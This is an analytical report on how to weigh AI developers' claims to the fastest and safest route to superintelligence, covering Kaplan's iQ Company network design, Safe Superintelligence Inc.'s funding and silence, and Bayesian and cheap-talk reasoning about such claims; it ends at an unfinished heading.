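# Claims to the Fastest and Safest Path to Superintelligence: How to Assess What AI Developers Say About Themselves

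## What the claim says and who makes it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies and some researchers outside the large laboratories are trying to build it, and a number of them say their own method will get there sooner and more safely than the alternatives. These claims are self-assessments, and outsiders have checked few of them.

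Craig Kaplan, who runs the consulting firm iQ Company, makes the claim most plainly. In *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (2024), he calls his company's design "the fastest approach" to superintelligence and, in the next paragraph, "the safest approach". He then says it is also the most profitable.

About a year and a half later, two researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, made a similar claim for a quite different method. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) calls for developers to build AI that does research alongside human scientists, and says this "will both get us there faster, and more safely". It concludes that the alternative, AI that improves itself with no human involved, is neither the fastest way to superintelligence nor the safest.

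Three other developers have made related but weaker statements. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with two partners in June 2024. When Nolan (2025) described the company in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup*, it had no revenue and no product ready for market. OpenAI's statement is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The relevant sentence, preserved in the forum copy *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, sorts possible futures by how soon AGI arrives and how quickly much more powerful systems follow it (the "takeoff"). Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* for an open network that no company or government owns.

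| Claimant | Route proposed | Wording | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, iQ Company | A network of many AI agents and people working under common, readable rules | "the fastest approach"; "the safest approach" | "existing approaches" |
| Safe Superintelligence Inc. | One laboratory with one product, working on safety and capability together | "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead" | Nobody |
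| OpenAI in 2023 | AGI soon, with a gradual transition afterwards | "Many of us think the safest quadrant" is "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" | Later arrival or a faster takeoff |
| Weston and Foerster, Meta FAIR | AI that does AI research together with human scientists | "will both get us there faster, and more safely" | AI that improves itself without people |
| Goertzel | A decentralized network that combines neural networks with explicit logic | "Open, Decentralized and Neural-Symbolic is the Safest Route" | Closed corporate laboratories; uncoordinated models that anyone can download |

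Only Kaplan claims both the fastest and the safest path. Goertzel claims only the safest, although Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, presents him as an advocate of "decentralized acceleration". Safe Superintelligence Inc. compares its own safety with its own capability, so it could keep its promise even if every other developer reached superintelligence first. Its chief executive has also signed a statement, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduces, that society "may need the option to buy time".

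The 2023 sentence from OpenAI is about short timelines, not OpenAI's method, and if short timelines are safer, that holds whichever developer shortens them. OpenAI's position has also changed since then. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI wrote after pausing training of its most capable models in September 2026, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposes that developers demonstrate safeguards before they pass each new threshold.

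The claimants hedge inconsistently, sometimes within one document. In the introduction to his white paper, Kaplan writes that his path "potentially represents" the fastest one, but he drops the "potentially" a few pages later. iQ Company summarises one of his 2024 conference talks as saying that the safest and fastest path to AGI "may be" a network of AI and human agents, and another as saying that the fastest path "could be the safest if appropriately designed", which could be said of almost any path. On its *Consulting* page, which addresses paying customers, iQ Company calls the designs "faster, more profitable, and safer than existing approaches", without hedging. Weston and Foerster write "will" in their abstract and "we expect" in the body. Goertzel writes "is the Safest Route" in his subtitle but "the strongest available bet" in his text, where he also lists the places he thinks his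 case is weakest. It seems fair to judge each claimant on the hedged version, which they would presumably defend under questioning, though it is a much smaller claim than the one on iQ Company's sales page.

### Four claims in one

"Fastest and safest" bundles together four statements:

1. The method works, meaning that it leads to superintelligence at all.
2. It gets there sooner than every rival method.
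3. It is safer than every rival method.
4. It is safe enough in absolute terms that people could reasonably accept the risk that remains.

Whether a method works is a question of capability, meaning what an AI system can do, whether or not doing it is safe. Developers usually answer with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. A rising score is some evidence that a method is making progress, but poor evidence that it is faster than other methods. Showing that would require running the others with comparable money, staff and computing power. Kaplan calls his design the fastest because developers can assemble it from existing models without waiting for larger ones. That would let them start early, but it doesn't show that they would reach superintelligence.

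Safety claims need different evidence from capability claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas safety research has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do, even by trying hard. A 99.9% score on a benchmark is excellent evidence of capability, but a safety claim has to rule out the failures in the other 0.1%.

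Developers put much of their safety evidence into system cards, the reports they publish with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks. A system card can support a statement about that one model. To show that the model is safer than every rival, someone would have to run the same tests on the rivals. To show that it is safe enough, the developer needs an upper limit on how often serious failures occur, and establishing a low limit takes many trials. A standard rule of thumb in statistics is that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes around 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result applies to real use only if the trials resemble it.

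A route to superintelligence can be safer than every rival and still not be safe enough. Suppose that one route carried a 5% chance of killing everyone and every other route carried 10%. The developer of the first could truthfully advertise it as the safest in the world. With some eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of killing everyone still amounts to about 400 million expected deaths.

The 10% in that example is Kaplan's own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Shapira, in *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, reports that Kaplan expects to bring it below 1% by giving millions of people a "personal superintelligence", and below 0.01% by linking these into networks. Aiming below 1% makes sense, because a 1% risk, though a tenfold improvement, would still mean 80 million expected deaths. Kaplan deserves credit for naming an absolute target,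 which none of the wording in the table does. But his figures are personal estimates, and they can't be checked by experiment, since that would take 30,000 trials of an event that can't be repeated.

In 2023, OpenAI had a view on which timing was safest. The forum post *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI* quotes a passage from that year in which the company also called the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe "an open research question". The two statements are consistent, because Altman and his colleagues could rank the options without believing that anyone yet knew how to make the best one safe enough.

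### What a claimant has to specify

None of the claims in the table can be tested as worded. A claimant would first have to name a milestone, a harm, a set of rivals and a date.

The milestone matters because the claimants have different goals. Kaplan defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform humans on any cognitive task, but he also writes that a 1956 program that proved mathematical theorems arguably had it in one narrow domain. Altman's post was about AGI. Weston and Foerster want "co-superintelligence", in which AI also raises what people themselves can do, so the "there" in their sentence refers to a somewhat different goal from anyone else's.

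*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses a much stricter definition. It uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and reserves superintelligence for one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. At a minimum, a superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that only matched human experts in every field would be more capable than the paper's AGI but would not count as superintelligence. Because definitions differ, two laboratories could claim years apart to have reached superintelligence first, and both could be right by their own definitions.

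The word "safest" doesn't specify which harm is meant. Altman's post lists misuse, drastic accidents and societal disruption as separate risks, and a method can reduce one without reducing another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without acting as an agent. It calls this design "safe by design" but does not claim it is also the fastest route. The design addresses accidental loss of control, but according to the paper, preventing misuse takes further technical, security and legal measures. Goertzel thinks his network would guard against a single company or state controlling AGI, but he grants that a small group with a far weaker AI might still build a bioweapon.

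Claimants also tend to use "aligned" as if it meant "safe". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, so a well-aligned system is not safe in the hands of a terrorist. Goertzel complains that people switch between a "warm" sense of the word, in which the AI shares human goals, and a "cold" one, in which it never does anything horrible to people, whatever its goals. He thinks only the cold kind is needed to avoid catastrophe. OpenAI now also warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

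The "existing approaches" in the comparison keep improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. On that trend, the approaches that existed when Kaplan published in July 2024 had less than a hundredth of the effective compute available by the autumn of 2026. Kaplan also writes that his network can absorb any stronger model, and will therefore always be more intelligent than any of its components. This makes the comparison very hard for the network to lose, since every advance by a competitor also improves the network. A fair test would fix in advance which models the network may use.

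Kaplan gives more dates than most, but they are imprecise. In 2024 he wrote that safe superintelligence was possible "today", cited estimates of two to ten years for its arrival, and spoke of a lead of two to three years over the projected timeline. Together, these statements fit any arrival from 2024 to about 2032. A safety claim should also say how long the system will stay safe, because a system could pass every check in its first year and fail in its fifth. Kaplan promises alignment at the start, but openly says that his designs do not guarantee that the system's values will stay the same as it evolves.

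A version of his claim about speed that is specific enough to test might be that by the end of 2028 a network built only from models on sale in July 2024 will outperform panels of leading experts in twenty named fields, and that no single model from any other developer will do so for another two years. To be testable, the claim about safety would need a named harm, an agreed way of counting it, and the same count for competitors over the same years.

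### Rival routes

Barring a tie, only one route can be the fastest and only one the safest, and these may be different routes. Kaplan and Goertzel both claim the safest, so at least one of them is wrong. A reader who knows nothing else about the two has to split less than 100% of their confidence between them, because the safest route may be one that nobody promotes.

The disagreement about speed is just as direct. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) describes a new class of companies betting that a closed loop of AI improving AI is the fastest route to superintelligence. Weston and Foerster reject this route as neither the fastest nor the safest, but investors are funding it anyway.

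The routes can mix. Genewein and colleagues discuss four pathways from AGI to superintelligence (more scale, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement) and stress that several may run in parallel. Weston and Foerster expect their collaboration between people and AI, if it succeeds, to produce a system that can improve itself. If the first superintelligence came out of a laboratory where people and AI agents did the early research together and the agents gradually took over the rest, Kaplan could credit the network, Weston and Foerster the collaboration, and the new companies the self-improvement loop. Unless they say beforehand what would count as success for another route, all of them could claim to have been right.

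## What an assertion, a reputation or an investment can show

Most people who hear that a route to superintelligence is both the fastest and the safest have no experiment to go on. They have the claim, the reputation of whoever made it, and sometimes news of an investment. Each is evidence of a kind, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far it should change a reader's mind.

### Bayes' rule and ten rival routes

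Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 1 in 100 becomes odds of 1 to 99:

*odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose there are ten routes to superintelligence, one of them is the fastest and one the safest, and a reader has no information that distinguishes them. Each route then has a 1 in 10 chance of being the fastest and the same chance of being the safest. Its chance of being both depends on how speed and safety are related. If they are independent, it is 1 in 100. If the fastest route is always the safest, it is 1 in 10, and if making a route safer always makes it slower, it could be zero.

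If a developer announces that its route is both the fastest and the safest, how much this matters depends on what it would have said if the claim were false. A company whose claim is false still needs investors and staff, and its founders probably believe the claim anyway, since few people spend years on a method they think is second best. If the company would make the announcement either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 1 in 100. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal "neutral", meaning that it leaves every prior belief unchanged.

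Perhaps developers with true claims are a little more likely to announce them. If 90% of them would, compared with 60% of developers with false claims, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and an announcement raises the probability that the claim is true from 1% to about 1.5%.

Suppose instead that the route passes a test that it would be 20 times more likely to pass if the claim were true than if it were false. The odds that the claim is true rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. That is a large increase for one piece of evidence, but the claim is still probably false.

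| Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 1 in 100 | Probability, starting from 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 3 | 3% | 25% |
| 20 | 17% | 69% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% |

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. A developer who could prove that speed and safety always go together would move the reader from the middle column to the right-hand one, which is equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. With five routes instead of ten, the independent case starts at 1 in 25, and the same test raises it to 45%. All of these figures favor the claimants, because they assume that at least one route works.

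### Why the most optimistic estimate is usually too high

The example treats the ten routes as interchangeable, but in practice people hear most about the routes someone judges outstanding. These judgments are error-prone, and selecting the route judged best makes the errors worse.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why choosing the option with the highest score tends to select an overestimate, even when no individual score is biased. Suppose ten routes are equally good, and someone scores each with errors that follow a bell curve, so that a score is as likely to be too high as too low. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above that route's true value (a standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error). With three routes the average excess is 0.85, and with thirty it is about 2.

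The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because the one that looks best is then more likely to be the best. The original numbers for that case came from a faulty simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows that the effect still shrinks as the gap between the options widens, but more slowly than the original numbers suggested.

The Bayesian remedy is to move every score towards the average before comparing them, and to move them further when they are less reliable. If the routes' true quality varies about as much as the errors in their scores, the right correction is to halve each score's distance from the average. A route that seems three points safer than average should then count as one and a half points safer.

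The selection can also happen twice. If ten founders each pursue the best-looking of ten equally good ideas, and an investor then backs the founder whose idea scores highest, the investor has in effect picked the best-looking of a hundred ideas. The expected overestimate grows from 1.5 standard deviations to about 2.5, even though nobody has lied.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related effect on who acts. In its model, everyone in a group wants the common good, and each person can launch an initiative without the others' consent. Each person estimates the initiative's value, with an independent error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With *N* people, the chance that at least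 one does so is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten.

One of their historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues his idea, which started the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

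Founding a laboratory to build superintelligence looks like a similar decision. Researchers who think the danger is too great mostly don't found one, so the founders will tend to be people who think the danger is low. Their confidence is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the confidence of people picked at random from everyone qualified to judge.

The model doesn't fit perfectly, because it assumes that the initiative is worth the same whoever undertakes it. A founder can reasonably reply that superintelligence is coming anyway and that what matters is who builds it. But the question then becomes how much more careful this founder will be than the others, and the founders who act on that reasoning will tend to be those who rate their own carefulness most highly.

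Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back. In one version of their model, each member of a group of four should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises this advice, partly because Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support it. The criticism has some force against a general rule of conformity, since a society that always waited for agreement would lose good initiatives as well as bad ones. But it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which is enough to justify discounting the estimate of a group's most optimistic member.

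### What talk and silence convey

This report has so far assumed that speakers are honest. Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot verify. They have worked out how much such statements can convey when the speaker has a stake in what the listener believes.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender talking to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. It shows that the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval the truth lies in.

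For example, suppose the safety of a route can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The public wants to estimate it accurately, and the developer wants the public's estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth. Precise reports wouldn't stay credible, because the developer would inflate each one and the public would learn to discount it. The most the developer can credibly report is whether the route's safety is below or above 0.3. The public then estimates 0.15 if the report is "below" and 0.65 if it is "above". A developer whose route is at exactly 0.3 wants the public to estimate 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either report. Developers with less safe routes prefer to report "below" and those with safer routes prefer to report "above", so the public can believe both reports. If the developer instead wants the estimate to be 0.25 higher than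 the truth, even these two reports aren't credible, and the public learns nothing from them.

In a language with two words, "the safest route ever devised" means the same as "fairly safe".

Talk can convey more when the speaker and the listener want the same things. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while talk between opponents in a zero-sum game is no more than "babbling". AI developers fall between these extremes. Like the public, they don't want a catastrophe, but they also want customers, and a developer that wants money regardless of the truth will make the same claims whether or not they are true.

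This suggests paying most attention to what developers say against their own interest. Kaplan's admission that his designs do not guarantee stable values is more informative than his superlatives, because an inventor who cared only about selling his designs would have left it out.

Few real statements are pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end are statements that listeners can verify, so a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, and listeners can learn something from silence. The standard sources for this result are Milgrom (1981) and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

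Suppose ten developers have run the same safety test, their scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and anyone can check a published score. If they all stay silent, the public assumes each scored the average, 5.5, so the developer with a 10 would rather publish. That lowers the average of the remaining nine to 5, which gives the developer with a 9 even more reason to publish, and so on down the list. In the end only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, so the public can infer its score even if it stays silent.

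Milgrom's version, which has a salesman and a buyer, depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure is free and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that everything else is no better than the worst of those. A reader shown a laboratory's three best results could assume the same about the results it left out.

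For AI developers several of these assumptions fail:

- A developer may have no result to report. According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive can hide a bad result by keeping quiet, since buyers can't distinguish that silence from the silence of a seller who has learned nothing.
- Disclosure can give away trade secrets. When OpenAI published a history of its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), it said that the figures were competitively sensitive, and a full description of a training method would presumably be more so.
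- Disclosure can be dangerous. If a method really did lead quickly to superintelligence, publishing it would hand it to people who might leave out the safety half. Bostrom and colleagues mention cases of this kind, in which releasing the information is itself the risky initiative.

These are good reasons to withhold a method but much weaker reasons to withhold safety test results, because a developer can often report how a system behaved without explaining how to build it.

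### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is a useful case because outsiders have almost nothing to judge it by except an assertion, a reputation and a series of investments.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. makes its assertion on a single web page. It calls itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it will go directly for superintelligence without selling lesser products on the way. It promises to keep safety ahead of capability and says that its business model insulates both from short-term commercial pressure. The company does not explain on the page how it measures safety or capability, so nobody outside can tell whether safety is ahead.

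SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to the timeline in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) by the forecasting firm FutureSearch. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in June 2025 and failed. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders and its chief executive, then left for Meta, and Sutskever replaced him.

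On 27 July 2026 SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership. In their joint release, NVIDIA (2026) said it had invested after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", and that its next generation of hardware would give SSI about ten times as much computing power. Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia did not disclose the sum, but Verdict reported that Bloomberg put it at $5 billion. That would bring the total SSI has raised to about $8 billion, for a company of roughly 50 people.

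In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would launch a model that month. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported on 26 August that the launch would come by early the following week, and that some experts believed SSI had already released the model in secret. It also repeated speculation that the model could keep learning after training by changing its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as it read. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told the newspaper that he saw no proof such a model would be safer, and that constant learning might change its nature in unexpected ways.

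FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) reports that, as of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. FutureSearch gave a 5% chance that SSI would release one before the new year.

Baker was better informed than most people, but he stood to gain from excitement about SSI, and he was wrong about the date. FutureSearch raised its estimate of the chance of a 2026 release to 38% in August and has since lowered it.

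#### The case for trusting Sutskever

Sutskever's record is unusually strong. Nvidia and SSI list contributions to AlexNet (the image-recognition network that set off the current era of AI), the Go-playing program AlphaGo, sequence-to-sequence learning and the GPT models, and say that he led the research behind OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model. Luck is a poor explanation for his close involvement in so many advances over more than a decade, although anyone who picks out the most successful researcher in a field should expect some luck in the record.

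He has also given things up. At OpenAI he headed the Superalignment team, which SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) describes as now defunct, and Globes traces his break with Altman to a dispute over how far to restrain development for the sake of safety. SSI could surely have sold a chatbot by now. A founder who cared only about revenue would probably have done so, which makes the absence of products mildly reassuring about his motives. It would be more reassuring if investors had not supplied $8 billion in the meantime. (Large laboratories have taken costly actions of their own, including pauses in training.)

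As a rough estimate, suppose Sutskever's record makes his route three times as likely to be the fastest as each of nine rivals. Its chance of being the fastest is then 3 in 12, or 25%. His record consists mostly of advances in capability, so suppose it provides no evidence about safety, and the chance that his route is the safest stays at 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2.5%. A reader who gives him the same advantage on safety would get about 6%. Both figures are several times the 1% for an unknown claimant, and reputation ought to count for that much, but they are still small.

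FutureSearch's view of SSI is similarly mixed. Among the new research start-ups, it rates SSI as the most credible challenger to the leading laboratories, but it expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model only around April 2031. If that forecast is right, SSI is unlikely to be the fastest.

#### The case for secrecy

SSI's silence is weaker evidence against the company than the disclosure theory implies. A company with 50 employees and an original idea has good reason to hide the idea from competitors with far more staff and computing power. If Sutskever believes the idea leads to superintelligence, he also has a safety reason to hide it, and that reason is stronger if he is right.

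It is also fairly common for companies of this type to release little to the public. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 research start-ups founded over two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

Suppose a laboratory with a true claim had an 80% chance of staying silent this long, and one with a false claim had a 95% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 0.84, and a 2.5% probability that the claim is true would fall to about 2.1%. Even with other numbers, it is hard to make the silence about SSI's *method* change this probability much in either direction.

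SSI's silence about safety is harder to excuse, because the company could define "ahead", or say what test result would make it stop scaling, without showing competitors how to build anything. Perhaps it has no system advanced enough for such tests to mean much. In that case, the promise that safety "always remains ahead" is a statement of intent, and nobody has yet been able to see whether SSI can keep it.

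### What an investor's private look can establish

Nvidia's investment is the best outside evidence in SSI's favour. Nvidia knows a great deal about AI, saw research that the public hasn't, and then apparently invested billions of dollars. It seems reasonable to conclude that SSI has a real research programme, and that people with relevant expertise thought it worth a large experiment.

It is less clear that the investors thought the research would succeed. Suppose a stake would pay back twenty times its cost if the research worked and nothing if it failed. The investment breaks even at a 5% chance of success, so a sensible investor might buy in even with a 90% chance of losing the money.

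Nvidia had other reasons to invest. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* points out that the deal helps Nvidia fend off Google as a rival supplier. Globes expects SSI to spend the money on Nvidia's processors. NVIDIA (2025) also announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and it has made a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up led by a former OpenAI executive. At most one of the three can be on the fastest route. If Nvidia would back a true claimant 90% of the time and a typical well-known false one 30% of the time, its investment has a likelihood ratio of 3, which is useful evidence but far short of 20.

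The other investors' decisions add less evidence than the same number of independent decisions would, because investors talk to each other and most of them were probably relying on Sutskever's reputation. If five investors had each examined the research independently, and each decision had a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 32. If all five relied only on Sutskever's reputation, their decisions would be no stronger evidence than one of them, and a reader who has already counted that reputation should give them almost no weight. Sequoia Capital's *Safe Superintelligence* page repeats the company's slogan and gives no indication of what the firm examined.

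SSI's valuation needs a similar discount. Milgrom's paper includes a model of the "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the prize, because the bidder with the highest estimate wins. Funding rounds for private companies are not quite auctions, but the investors who set the $32 billion price were those willing to pay it. Investors who thought SSI was worth a tenth as much stayed out and had no easy way to bet against it.

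Nvidia's look at SSI's research establishes very little about safety. The joint release gives the research's goal, "to unlock a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", but mentions no safety test, result or examiner. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia had spoken of "significant research milestones". The release doesn't contain any, and a research milestone need not be an advance in safety.

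An investor's concerns also differ from the public's. Nvidia can lose no more than its stake if SSI's research fails, and it gains if the research succeeds commercially. If SSI built something powerful and unsafe, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in either company. Nvidia's executives could be harmed too, so they have some reason to care about safety, and they may well have asked Sutskever searching questions about alignment. But if they did, nobody outside knows what they asked or whether a bad answer would have stopped the deal. A formal outside audit would have to set out its questions and the consequences of a bad answer in advance.

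## What a design document can show

Sutskever has published almost nothing about how his route to superintelligence works, but Kaplan has published a good deal, so outsiders can examine Kaplan's reasoning as well as his reputation. Kaplan's 2024 white paper briefly describes the whole design and gives reasons for calling it both the fastest and the safest route.

### How the network would work

The network consists of people and AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions. Each agent starts as an existing language model, which its owner customises with further training. Nobody needs to understand what goes on inside an agent.

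A "common symbolic architecture" connects the agents. Symbolic AI, the dominant kind until the 1980s, represents knowledge as explicit rules that a person can read, but programmers never managed to write enough rules to match the knowledge of a five-year-old. Neural networks learn for themselves but store what they learn in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Kaplan wants neural networks inside the agents and symbolic rules between them.

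A request for a cheaper water filter might go through the network as follows, though the white paper includes no end-to-end example of its own. The network records the goal in a standard format and splits the problem into parts. One agent proposes a material, another estimates the cost, and a human engineer objects that the material would clog. Every proposal and objection goes into a log, and network-wide rules determine which steps an agent may take. An auditor could later trace who suggested what.

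People and their agents would also vote on the system's ethics and behaviour. Kaplan hopes that millions will take part, so that a few programmers don't choose the values for everyone. In *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague, he added that each agent should carry its owner's values and that some agents should watch the others.

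Kaplan's patent applications give a second reason for calling this approach the fastest, besides the head start from existing models. According to the abstracts on iQ Company's *Publications* page, the method is the fastest because it begins with a network of people, who "by definition" can do any intellectual task at least as well as the average human. By this standard, a large company also has general intelligence, and the network would have it on its first day without any AI. Meeting the standard therefore doesn't show when AI will outperform the best humans.

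His case for "safest" starts from a lesson he takes from IBM, that designing defects out of software works better than finding them by testing. Developers now train a language model first and then have people penalise its bad answers, which Kaplan compares to a game of Whack-a-Mole. He says his design deals with three problems:

- Nobody can see how a language model reaches its answers (the transparency problem). Kaplan's answer is that the network can be transparent even if the agents are not.
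- Nobody knows how to build a language model that is safe from the start (the design problem). His answer is to design the rules that coordinate the agents.
- Nobody knows how to keep the goals of a much smarter system in line with humanity's (the alignment problem). His answer is to have large numbers of people teach the system and vote on its conduct.

He writes that his approach "solves" the first two problems and "helps solve" the third.

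### The record behind the design

iQ Company's publications contain no sign that anyone has built the network. In the white paper, Kaplan says that turning the design into a working system involves many implementation details, and that "iQ has completed this work". This could be read as a claim to have a finished system. But he then refers readers to more than 1,800 pages of inventions and design disclosures, so he probably means a finished design. The timeline on iQ Company's *About iQ* page describes the period from 2024 to the present as "Actively seeking partners to implement Safe SuperIntelligence".

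iQ Company states on its home page, *Designing Safe Democratic SuperIntelligence*, that "The architecture exists", and offers ten free white papers there. The publication list on its *Research* page includes no test of the network, and Kaplan described none in the podcast interview. The closest title is a 2025 white paper, *Can LLMS Pick Stocks?*, which addresses a much narrower question.

The same list includes *Designing Safe SuperIntelligence*, which Springer published in 2025 in connection with a conference on AGI. Peer review of a design paper is evidence that other researchers found the proposal coherent and worth discussing, but not of how the network would behave, because the reviewers have no network to observe.

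#### The patent filings

iQ Company lists seven patent applications on AGI and superintelligence, all of them pending. Their numbers begin with 63, which the US patent office uses for provisional applications. A provisional application secures a filing date. The office doesn't examine it, and it lapses after a year unless the inventor follows it with a full application. Kaplan did follow up at least three, since his white paper cites international applications with the same titles. Together these run to 545 pages and make 226 claims.

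The length of the patent applications suggests that the applicant has thought about the details. It doesn't show that the patent office agrees with the abstracts, in which he calls his own invention the fastest or the safest. iQ Company also has many granted patents, on subjects such as forecasting and collective problem-solving, and says that they informed the newer designs.

#### The stock forecasts

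Kaplan's strongest evidence comes from finance. In *Forecasting Stock Prices Using Collective Intelligence* (2001), he reports a test with 63 people he recruited through a local environmental group. Over 11 trading days, they made 785 forecasts of the next day's closing prices. Software combined these into 401 collective forecasts, giving more weight to people with better track records on the stock being forecast.

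Simulated trades on those forecasts gained 0.11%, which beat the NASDAQ index by 12.4 percentage points. Kaplan calculated that the chance of doing so well by luck was under 2%. However, the NASDAQ was falling steeply, and holding cash would have beaten it by 12.29 points.

Forecasts that combined four or more people gained 3.23%, while those from one or two people gained 0.02%. One would expect this difference if collective intelligence improved the forecasts. But only 16 of the 401 forecasts combined four or more people, and 368 came from one or two. Kaplan acknowledged that the test was too small and too short to be conclusive.

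The next test was much better. Between May 2007 and July 2013, PredictWallStreet, the company he founded in 2006, released 12,235 forecasts before the market opened, so it could not adjust them afterwards. PredictWallStreet (2013) calculated that trading on the forecasts would have returned 11.7% a year, compared with 4.3% for holding the S&P 500 index.

The calculation left out trading costs, although the hypothetical portfolio bought its positions each morning and closed them by the end of the day. Over about 252 trading days a year, an 11.7% return comes to roughly 0.044% a day, or 1.3 cents on a $30 share. Trading costs of that size would have eliminated the entire profit. PredictWallStreet mentions the missing costs as a limitation and warns that its results are hypothetical.

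The 2018 result involved real money. Kaplan says that his company powered a hedge fund that traded billions of dollars and ranked in the top ten that year. The white paper cites a video about his own work for this and doesn't name the ranking. The fund could also have done well that year by luck. If a ranking covered 100 funds of equal skill, each would have a 10% chance of reaching the top ten in any year, and a 61% chance of doing so at least once in nine years.

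Other researchers found support for the underlying idea. Christopher Avery, Judith Chevalier and Richard Zeckhauser studied about 2.5 million stock picks that users submitted to a website run by the Motley Fool, an investment company, between November 2006 and December 2008. *The 'CAPS' Prediction System and Stock Market Returns*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that buying the stocks with unusually many positive picks, and betting against those with unusually many negative ones, returned over 9% a year.

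It seems fair to conclude from the financial results that crowds of amateurs have useful information about stocks and that Kaplan knows how to extract some of it, but these results have no bearing on safety. Stock forecasting is also an unusually convenient task, because everyone answers the same simple question and the right answer is known a day later, which lets the software learn whom to trust. A network designing a drug or a legal system would get no daily correction. Kaplan made a similar point in 2001, when he said he had chosen stocks partly because assigning credit or blame in a general problem-solving system can be complex.

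### The safety claim as a safety case

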